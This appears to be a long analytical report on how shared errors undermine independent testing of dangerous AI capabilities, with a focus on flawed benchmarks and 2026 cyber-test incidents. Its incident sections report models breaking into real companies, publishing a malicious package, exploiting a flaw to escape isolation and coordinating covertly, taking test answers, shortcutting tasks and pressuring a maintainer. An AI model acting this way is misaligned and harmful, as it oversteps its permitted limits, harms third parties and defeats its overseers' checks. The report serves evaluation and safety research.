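Claveau and Grenier found a different exception, which can arise even with sources that are probably reliable. They distinguished between using tests with separate errors and using tests that examine different signs of the same danger. Suppose a dangerous model shows each of two warning signs 40% of the time and a safe model shows each 10% of the time. The testers share a 20% chance of being unreliable, and unreliable testers are equally likely to report every sign as present or every sign as absent. Two positive reports about the same sign give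 a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, while positive reports about two different signs give about 2.1. Even a dangerous model shows both signs only 16% of the time, so two positives are more likely to come from the testers' bias when they concern different signs than when they concern the same one.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best "an exception-prone rule of thumb". The exceptions don't undermine the beta-factor calculation much. In their model, tests that examine the same signs always confirm more when their errors are fully separate than when they are fully shared, and tests that differ in both signs and sources of error always confirm more than tests that differ in neither. The exceptions arise when tests examine different signs but share the same sources of error. For example, an outsider's test of a different laboratory skill might seem to strengthen a developer's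 biology claim, but it may add very little if both tests use the same faulty marking scheme.

### How to estimate the shared part

Nobody appears to have measured the shared part for tests of AI danger claims. The values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 are guesses chosen to show its effect. Nuclear engineers estimate the shared part for their components from records of past failures and update the estimates periodically. AI testers could do something similar if they knew how often each of two tests had been wrong about the same set of models, and how often both had been wrong about the same model.

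Suppose two tests examined 40 models that turned out to lack a capability, and each raised a false alarm on four of them. If their errors were independent, both tests would be wrong on the same model 0.4 times on average. If they were both wrong on two models, the beta-factor formula would give a shared part of about 0.47. The estimate would be 0.18 if they were both wrong on one model and 0.74 if they were both wrong on three. With so few cases, one more or one fewer joint error changes the estimate a lot. The testers would also need to count joint misses separately, because the causes of false alarms and misses may be shared to different degrees.

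Knowing which results were wrong is harder. Two tests that agree may both be right or both be wrong, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show how often they are wrong together. Knight and Leveson noticed that two earlier experiments on paired programs had treated an answer as correct whenever the programs agreed, so errors common to both could go undetected.

Testers could get the true answer in other ways. If a later team with better tools shows that an old model had a capability, every earlier test that didn't find it counts as a miss. Developers could also train some models to have a harmless skill and others to lack it, then ask testers to tell them apart. That would give many cases with known answers, although testers' errors on a harmless skill might differ from their errors on a dangerous one. It would take less work to collect faults that testers have already admitted, such as the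 leaked key in OpenAI's cyber range, and check how many other tests had the same fault. This would miss every fault that nobody has discovered, and those may be the ones that testers share most.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when failures are extremely rare, experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently. AI tests probably err often enough to avoid that problem, but testers run them on far fewer models than the million inputs Knight and Leveson used.

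For now, it makes sense to do the calculation with both a low and a high value for the shared part. The choice matters more after two null results than after two positives. Raising the shared part from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the probability of danger after two positives from 89% to 79%, which would rarely change anyone's decision. After two null results, it doubles the probability of danger from about 4% to 8%. If the outsider relied on the developer's own data, as METR partly did in its study of Anthropic, the higher value is the safer guess.

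## Choose tasks the developer does not share

Outside testers can usually replace a developer's tasks more easily than anything else they share with the developer, and METR has shown how much the choice of tasks matters. METR scores a model by its time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. In January 2026, METR changed both its tasks and the program that runs its tests, and METR (2026) compared the results.

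To isolate the effect of the program, METR ran three models on the new tasks in both its old program and Inspect, which UK AISI developed. Each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two. But with the full update, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

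An outsider who reruns a developer's benchmark changes the program that runs the model but keeps the tasks. The rerun can expose a misreported score or a set-up that holds the model back. For example, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks in METR's old program, probably because it prompted them more effectively. But any gaps in the tasks remain.

### A benchmark whose faults every user shared

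SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows that a benchmark can have many faults even after careful preparation. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers across the industry later reported scores on it. The scores are relevant to danger claims because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework.

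In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems, had flawed tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that required details a correct solution didn't need. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

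The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 struggled with, though The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover 362 of the problems.

Any institute that reran the benchmark to check a developer's score would have rejected the same correct solutions. The flawed problems also limited the score a model could reliably earn to about 84%, unless it guessed or already knew the missing details. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so scores had little room left to rise.

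Some models already knew the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced an original fix, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave details of a fix when told little more than the problem's identification number. All three had evidently seen some of the problems in training, which is known as contamination.

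Contamination makes a model look more capable and flawed tests make it look less capable, so the two faults partly cancel out in the total score. A plausible score therefore doesn't show that the benchmark is sound. Comparing several companies' scores also helps little if all their models have seen the answers.

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in discrediting a benchmark on which contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. That possible motive matters, but OpenAI was criticising a problem set it had prepared itself, and anyone can check its examples because the problems are public.

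OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Some of the faults make models look too capable, because the tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, but a review led by AI agents did so in only 4.1%. Testers who leave such checks to agents may therefore miss many of these faults.

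Models could also look up answers. In a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' change histories, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from those histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

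SWE-Bench Pro had different tasks from its predecessor, but both were built in much the same way, from changes programmers had made to existing software and the tests they had written for those changes. Programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests often reject other valid solutions. Different questions alone may not be enough to avoid shared errors, so an outside checker should look for tasks that were constructed differently.

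### When the tasks become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Two testers who use the same saturated benchmark will agree that a new model is no better than the last one, even if it is much better.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that many of those benchmarks were nearly saturated, and that newer, harder ones showed a large gap in the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks.

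The highest possible score on a benchmark is often below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past software flaws, were too vague to work from. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of attack the benchmark asks for. A model that scored 65% on ExploitGym might have done everything possible, but a reader who didn't know about the limit would think it had failed about a third of the time.

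### CyScenarioBench: one test for four developers

Irregular designed CyScenarioBench, the benchmark on which GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing, partly to avoid contamination and saturation. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the firm studies real cyber incidents, identifies the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new simulated organisations where a model faces similar decisions. Some have simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, and some have recordings of meetings from which it must extract a password. Irregular doesn't release the scenarios.

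Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all published scores on the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its attempts, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different developers were comparable, so the benchmark is useful for checking whether one model is better than another.

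The benchmark is much less useful for checking whether any of these models could attack a real company. If the simulated employees are too gullible, all four developers will overestimate that danger, and so will an institute that borrows the benchmark to check them. If a step in a scenario is broken, every model will score zero on that scenario, because only complete attacks count, and the developers will appear to agree that none of their models can carry out the attack.

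Irregular acknowledges that simulated companies can't fully reproduce the defences and human behaviour of real ones. It adds that the benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several AI agents working together, which is one way an attacker might use them, so every developer's score has the same gap.

Secrecy makes other faults harder to find. Engineers could audit SWE-bench Verified because anyone could read the problems, but outsiders can't audit CyScenarioBench that way. Epoch AI's assurance about comparability came from the vendor. Irregular also runs an evaluation platform that it says several leading developers use, so a fault there can affect more than one company. In 2026, a fault in its network set-up came to light. Until someone independent examines the scenarios, four low scores should count as little more than one null result.

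### Who measured the four-month doubling

Several organisations report that the length of task AI can complete on its own is doubling about every four months. They include a government institute, an independent forecasting group and a developer, which sounds like strong agreement. The tasks behind the figures tell a different story:

| Reported doubling time | Reported by | Whose tasks |
|---|---|---|
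| About 4 months | Anthropic | METR's |
| 4 and 4.5 months | AI Futures Project | METR's |
| 4.2 months | UK AISI | METR's |
| 4.7 months | UK AISI | UK AISI's own cyber tasks |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents the figure under the heading "Evidence from the outside world", and a footnote identifies the measure as METR's. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two forecasters' estimates of METR's trend. UK AISI calculated the 4.2 months itself, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from METR's results since late 2024. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* displays the same data. These groups chose different starting dates and made their own judgements, so they could have made separate mistakes in the analysis, but those differences would not correct a fault in METR's tasks.

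METR's doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Two groups that fit the same data from different starting dates can therefore disagree by more than any of the figures in the table.

The recent part of the trend depends on the longest tasks, where METR has the least evidence. Of its 228 tasks, 31 should take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated the horizon of an early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

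*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, points out that 82 of the 228 tasks take a person less than four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on 98% of these short tasks, so they give almost no information about how strong it is.

In a 2026 METR post, one of the method's main authors argues that the long-run trend is reliable anyway. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a moderate error in timing some of them would barely change the slope. But he also repeats a colleague's warning that METR may have misjudged the 2025 speed-up if it consistently over- or underestimated how long the longer tasks take. The four-month figures describe that recent, faster progress, so the error would affect all three that use METR's tasks.

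They could also inherit mistakes in METR's calculations. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its published measurements. Anyone who had quoted the old values had repeated the mistake, even if they were independent of METR.

UK AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is the only separate measurement in the table. Its tasks cover hacking, and the institute set their lengths by timing experts on over a third of them and asking experts to estimate the rest. Leaving out any single model keeps the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate has changed more over time. In November 2025 it was 8 months, which would have been weak support for a claim of four months, and by February 2026 it had fallen to 4.7.

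The agreement between METR and UK AISI is therefore evidence that progress on this kind of task is fast, but it is weaker evidence about messier work. Both organisations use self-contained tasks, measure difficulty in human hours and have few long tasks, so they could both be wrong about jobs that require background knowledge or cooperation with other people.

### Where to get separate tasks

Private tasks protect against contamination. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises testers to prefer private or newly built tasks, and to check whether a model can recite details of a task before solving it. But outsiders can't find errors in private tasks. A tester could reduce this problem by letting a few reviewers read the tasks in confidence. The tasks also have to be kept from the developer. CyScenarioBench is private, but an institute that used it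 to check Anthropic's score would be using the same tasks as Anthropic.

Writing new tasks is slow and expensive. METR's author calls both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", and says the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. Having three experts attempt each of five new 16-hour tasks would take 240 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts or the work of writing and checking the tasks. Cyber tasks also need simulated machines and networks. AISI found that teams often rewrote a lot of set-up code for each new benchmark, and released a tool, Inspect Cyber, to reduce the repetition.

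New tasks can also make results harder to compare over time. After METR updated its tasks, progress since 2023 appeared about 20% faster, partly because the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty. Tasks that a computer can mark may also resemble the exercises developers use to train their models, which can make the models seem more capable than they are in the real world. A METR author thinks this is hard to avoid, because testers would have to build more realistic exercises than the developers do.

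Evaluators can also take tasks from a different expert community. For GDPVal, a test of professional work, OpenAI had experts in various occupations write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. This avoids some of the problems with automatic grading, but OpenAI calls it resource-intensive. The results may also be harder to interpret. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual tasks on a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. Anyone extending a claim about software to other work therefore needs separate evidence, though the difference doesn't refute the original claim.

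Tasks from another community can even cast doubt on the original measure. METR's method assumes that longer tasks are harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect how long a job takes. METR's author says he still doesn't know the reason for the discrepancy.

An expert community's test is no longer independent once developers adopt it. SecureBio's virology questions now appear in OpenAI's system cards, so an outsider who used them to check OpenAI's biology claims would be repeating a test OpenAI already uses.

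The easiest protection is a known-answer control, a task whose correct result the tester already knows. If a model solves a task that is impossible from the information given, it has probably seen the answer or found a way round the test. The 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved served this purpose by accident. The reverse check is to give the grader several correct solutions written in different ways, which would have exposed many of the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified. CyberGym has a known-answer control built in. A model must make a program crash, and the crash counts only if a repaired version doesn't crash too.

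Controls take up some of the tester's limited time with the model, and they detect only the faults their designer thought of. For example, a model that fails an impossible control task may still have seen the answers to the other tasks. Controls are worth including anyway when an outsider has to rerun the developer's tasks, because they can reveal faults that go unnoticed when the outsider's scores match the developer's.

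### UK AISI's own tasks

UK AISI has gone furthest towards separating its tasks from the developers'. Since 2023 it has maintained its own cyber tests, including capture-the-flag tasks at four levels, from no cyber expertise to expert. It can give the same tasks to models from different companies without relying on the companies' own benchmarks. Its change from 8 months to 4.7 months shows that its results aren't simply copied from METR's.

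Even so, UK AISI is running out of difficult tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, far below the 100 million it allows in its cyber ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

The limit therefore keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the newest can do. An outsider can accept that when comparing models, but not when checking how dangerous the best one is. UK AISI is building new cyber ranges and adding active defences, which none of its older ranges had. It will have to keep doing this, since a suite that took years to build can become too easy within a few model releases.

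## Check the test environment: the Irregular incidents of 2026

Separate tasks give little protection if they run on the same faulty computers. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model had broken into at least one real organisation during a cybersecurity test. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three. All four companies had tested their models in environments run by Irregular, which had mistakenly left those environments connected to the internet, so the reports are not the independent corroboration they appear to be when read separately. This is the clearest documented common-mode failure in AI testing so far.

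### One open connection, four companies

The tests were capture-the-flag tasks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm hadn't configured the isolation controls, and he cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

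One scenario asked the model to help a malicious employee get into their medium-sized company's live database. Irregular had also made up the company's name without noticing that a real website had the same one. The instructions gave the simulated company's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models kept to those. In a handful, a model attacked the real site instead.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the site lacked several common protections, so most leading models could break into it easily. Irregular therefore doesn't think the incident shows anything notable about the abilities or behaviour of any one model. It adds that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's and aren't materially separate incidents.

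On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber tests. Among 141,006 runs it found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In the four most serious runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

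Such rare events were easy to miss. They usually happened hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of attacks the model was supposed to make. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

The break-ins happened over half a year, but the four companies disclosed them within about seven weeks. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* dates one by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to January. Google's took place in May and Meta's in early July. The disclosures came close together because OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to search, and Irregular then notified its other customers.

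Together, the four reports are almost no evidence that models can escape from a sealed test environment, though some readers took them that way. The open connection could have produced the same reports even if no model had that ability, so each report, including the first, has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for that claim.

### How far the shared cause goes

Irregular says the issue came from a single scenario. Anthropic describes three, and the matching name explains only one of them. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's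 systems. In the third, an unreleased model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 targets online and broke into one company's application.

Irregular's account mainly explains the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He also pointed out that Irregular offers three explanations for the match: a mistake by its staff, a domain too obscure to find, and domains that people register after the test is written. Rechecking names, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would directly address only the third. Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were, and it has a commercial interest in counting them as one.

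All the Irregular cases involved an open connection, but only some involved a matching name. What a model did once it was online depended partly on the model.

Google's case probably has the same cause, at least in part. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that Google blamed the internet access on a bug in the test environment, and that Irregular called it the "same issue". The open connection fits that account. The matching name is a less certain cause, because one name can't by itself lead to three companies. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Gemini guessed passwords at one company and used credentials from a public repository at the other two. Irregular mentions a model that moved from the site with the matching name to one with a similar name and found publicly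 posted credentials there. That resembles part of Google's case, but Irregular doesn't say whose model it was.

Anthropic had missed the January case because its first review left out a set of test sessions. In September, Anthropic said that all four of its incidents involved the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. In a wider search, it had also used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The search did find the four known incidents again, which serves as a known-answer control. But as a reviewer, Claude might overlook the same signs it misread during the tests, so it would be worth having people or another company's model review a sample.

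### Incidents with other causes

Several other break-ins and rule violations came to light in the same weeks. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating them all as one repeated failure. The quickest way to separate them is to ask who ran the environment and how the model got online:

| Models tested | Who ran the environment | How the models got online |
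|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google models | Irregular | Irregular left the connection open by mistake |
| OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | The models exploited an unknown flaw |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models in a cyber range | UK AISI | UK AISI allowed access deliberately |
| Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | Frontier Security, an American testing firm | The firm's list of permitted sites left GitHub reachable |

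The Hugging Face case was a real escape. OpenAI's environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages to the isolated machines. They used the flaw to reach an online computer, then took test answers from Hugging Face's database. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack.

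UK AISI, by contrast, had turned the internet on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI (2026) reported that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

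Agents overstepped in 8% of UK AISI's runs, and Claude reached real systems in about 0.004% of the runs Anthropic reviewed. This difference is weak evidence about the models, because UK AISI offered the internet as a tool, while the models in Irregular's tests had to discover that they were online.

GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two of the 19 actions in UK AISI's test, and in one it reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Counting the results as two companies' models misbehaving independently therefore slightly overstates the evidence.

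Even so, the Hugging Face and UK AISI incidents had different causes, so they add more evidence to the Irregular cases than a report from another Irregular client would. Together they support the claim that models given a hacking task will sometimes act against real systems they can reach. They don't show that models do this in ordinary use, since each incident happened in a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

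### What the break-ins are evidence of

The Irregular incidents are strong evidence that current models can break into poorly defended real systems without human help. The shared fault doesn't weaken this claim, because although the open connection let Claude reach its victims, Claude still had to find the weak passwords and exposed pages itself. The victims were real, so the result doesn't need to be extrapolated from a simulation.

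The incidents don't show what the models could do against well-defended targets. Anthropic says Claude used basic techniques and didn't find or exploit any complex flaws. The incidents also don't show what a criminal could do with the released products, because the models ran without the usual filters and monitoring. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, but that claim would need separate testing.

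It is harder to judge the models' behavior after signs appeared that their targets were real. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic's unreleased model stopped after working out that its target had no connection to the exercise, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Newer Claude models may behave better, but the scenarios differed, and Anthropic cautions that these weren't controlled comparisons.

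Anthropic's prompts had also told each of its models that it was offline. This can explain why a model mistook a real website for part of the exercise, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying the site as real. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company still blamed operational security but added two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. To measure these tendencies properly, a tester would have to tell the model the truth about its network.

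Faults in the test environment can also distort scores. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target in the runs with the matching name, and again in the run where it scanned 9,000 targets. If the target was unreachable for technical reasons, a failure there isn't evidence of what the model can do. Scores can also be too high. When Frontier Security ran Kimi K3 on UK AISI's benchmark software, the model copied the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key. Irregular hasn't named the set of tests affected by its incidents, but its description closely resembles CyScenarioBench, so anyone relying on CyScenarioBench scores should ask which environment produced them.

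### Records and notices to ask for

A commissioner can't prevent every fault, but can make sure someone can later work out which results a fault affected. A column in SC Media recommends that the evaluator keep a dated record of every run. The record should include the environment version, the target list, the model and its safeguard settings, whether other clients shared the system, and where to find the logs.

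The record should also include the network policy that was actually in force. Anthropic stated in the prompt that Claude was offline, but nobody had checked. Someone could probably have found the fault before the first run by trying to open an outside website from the machine that the model would use. The evaluator should repeat this test after every change to the environment, and check at the same time that nothing real now has the same name as a fictional target.

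Most contracts require an evaluator to report only problems in the client's own test, according to the column. It recommends that clients also be told of a fault found in another client's test if their own runs used the same configuration. The news travelled fairly quickly in July, when Anthropic told Irregular on the 27th and Irregular told OpenAI on the 29th. The public waited longer, because Google learned of its case in late July but confirmed it only in September. Public reports in August showed only three affected developers, so a government institute that relies on an evaluator's results needs to receive these notices directly.

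Clients should also have the right to ask which of their past runs used a faulty configuration. Without good records, the evaluator has to reconstruct the answer by hand, and may already have deleted some of the logs. If two organisations use the same evaluator, they should compare their records before counting their results as independent. If the environment versions match, both sets of results share any error that comes from the environment, even if the tasks are different.

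On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices for testing advanced AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several that would help here, including limiting agents to a strict list of permitted sites, routing their traffic through a monitored gateway, and planting decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. Kimi K3's copied answers show that operators also need to test the list of permitted sites.

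Irregular went further and cut off internet access entirely until it has a new containment process, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This is safer, but Irregular argues that offline tests are less realistic because real attackers use the internet. UK AISI tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a model fails an offline test, the tester should report that the model could not download tools, because a real attacker could.

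## Get enough access to the model and the records

Testers can choose their own tasks, run them on a reliable system and still get the wrong answer if the developer gives them too little access to the model and the records. They may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger.

### What goes wrong without each kind of access

| What the tester lacks | What can go wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
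| Anything beyond the public product | Safeguards and usage limits hide what the model can do | False reassurance |
| A helpful-only model | Refusals count as failures | False reassurance |
| The model's full reasoning text | The tester can't tell whether the model recognised the test, held back or cheated | Either |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own data) | Abilities that prompts don't bring out stay hidden | False reassurance |
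| The developer's own test results | Results that conflict with the published ones stay hidden | Either |
| Logs of complete runs | Cheating counts as success, or a broken task as failure | Either |
| Interviews with staff | The tester misunderstands what the records contain | Either |
| Enough time | Elicitation is weak, and nobody examines odd results | Mostly false reassurance |

Poor access weakens a null result much more than a positive one, because most of these gaps can hide an ability but few can make a model appear to have one it lacks.

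If the claim is about what customers can do, the public product is the right thing to test. A tester with only the helpful-only model will overstate the danger from customers. A commissioner whose claim covers both ability and real-world risk should ask for both versions.

A model's reasoning text can change how evaluators interpret a good result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it had been led to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. According to OpenAI, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The model may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

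Reading the logs can correct errors in the opposite direction. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by using shortcuts the test designers hadn't intended, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes no longer counted. A tester with only the scores would have reported the 13-hour estimate.

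Developers can also describe their internal results without giving outsiders much information. During one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. If true, that rules out a flat disagreement, but METR couldn't see whether both sets of tests had the same fault. Outsiders should ask for the full results, preferably after finishing their own tests, so that the developer's numbers don't influence their choices.

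### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have. The statement to METR is the weakest form of disclosure the paper describes.

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Access to helpful-only models, checkpoints or raw reasoning text also counts as black-box, since none of these lets the tester look inside the model. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and some fine-tuning. The tester might see, for example, the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which allows a more precise estimate of how often the model would give a dangerous answer than sampling its replies does. White-box access gives testers full access to the internals,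 so they can change them and see what happens.

The paper defines three levels, each pairing one of these types of access with an amount of information. Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, which the paper considers suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is much more capable than the previous one. Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, including the developer's full test reports and transcripts. It suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

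Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match the standards in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. On their reading, Level 1 corresponds to current "best practice", so a developer could meet the code's lowest standard while showing outsiders almost none of its own evidence.

They derived the levels from published test reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They cite studies in which testers with access to a model's internals found harmful behaviour that prompting had missed, but they didn't measure how much a danger score changes from one level to the next. A commissioner can therefore use the levels to describe the access a tester had, but not to calculate how far to discount a null result.

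The EU code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, so they fall back on public benchmarks and basic prompting. Relying on these makes their errors more likely to overlap with the developer's.

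Irregular's stated turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations is shorter still. If there are 3,000 runs, one person reading around the clock for 72 hours would have less than a minute and a half for each, far too little to notice a break-in deep inside a long log.

A longer window also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the version that outsiders tested for 20 days may differ from the one it releases. Testers need to record exactly which checkpoint they had. A mix-up over checkpoints complicates the outside results on Claude Mythos Preview.

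### When the developer chooses what outsiders see

More access to the same material doesn't make testers independent of each other. The developer usually picks the checkpoint, recommends the settings and decides which transcripts to hand over. If it gives every tester an early checkpoint weaker than the released model, they will all underestimate the released model for the same reason.

In the earlier example of a test that detects only half of the capable models, one null result left the probability of danger at 0.19. A second null result from a test with independent errors would lower it to about 0.12. If all the errors in both tests come from material that both testers received, the probability stays at 0.19.

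Advice on settings can create the same problem. OpenAI gives outside evaluators guidance on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding tool. This is a sensible guard against weak elicitation. But if Codex handles some kind of task badly, every baseline will be too low on that kind of task. Testers can follow the advice and also run the model in software the developer didn't recommend.

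Safeguard tests can also depend on the developer's choices. UK AISI found an attack that made GPT-5.5 give forbidden cyber help on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's choice of requests hardly matters here because the attack worked, but a failed attack would have shown only that the safeguards held for those requests.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

In August 2026, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published accounts of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the only outside investigation, and both organisations published the resulting report by Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI's report drew partly on their findings, so some agreement between the two reports was inevitable.

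OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had built inside Artifactory, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, most of them from an unreleased OpenAI model. The investigators could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times, but they couldn't search its systems themselves.

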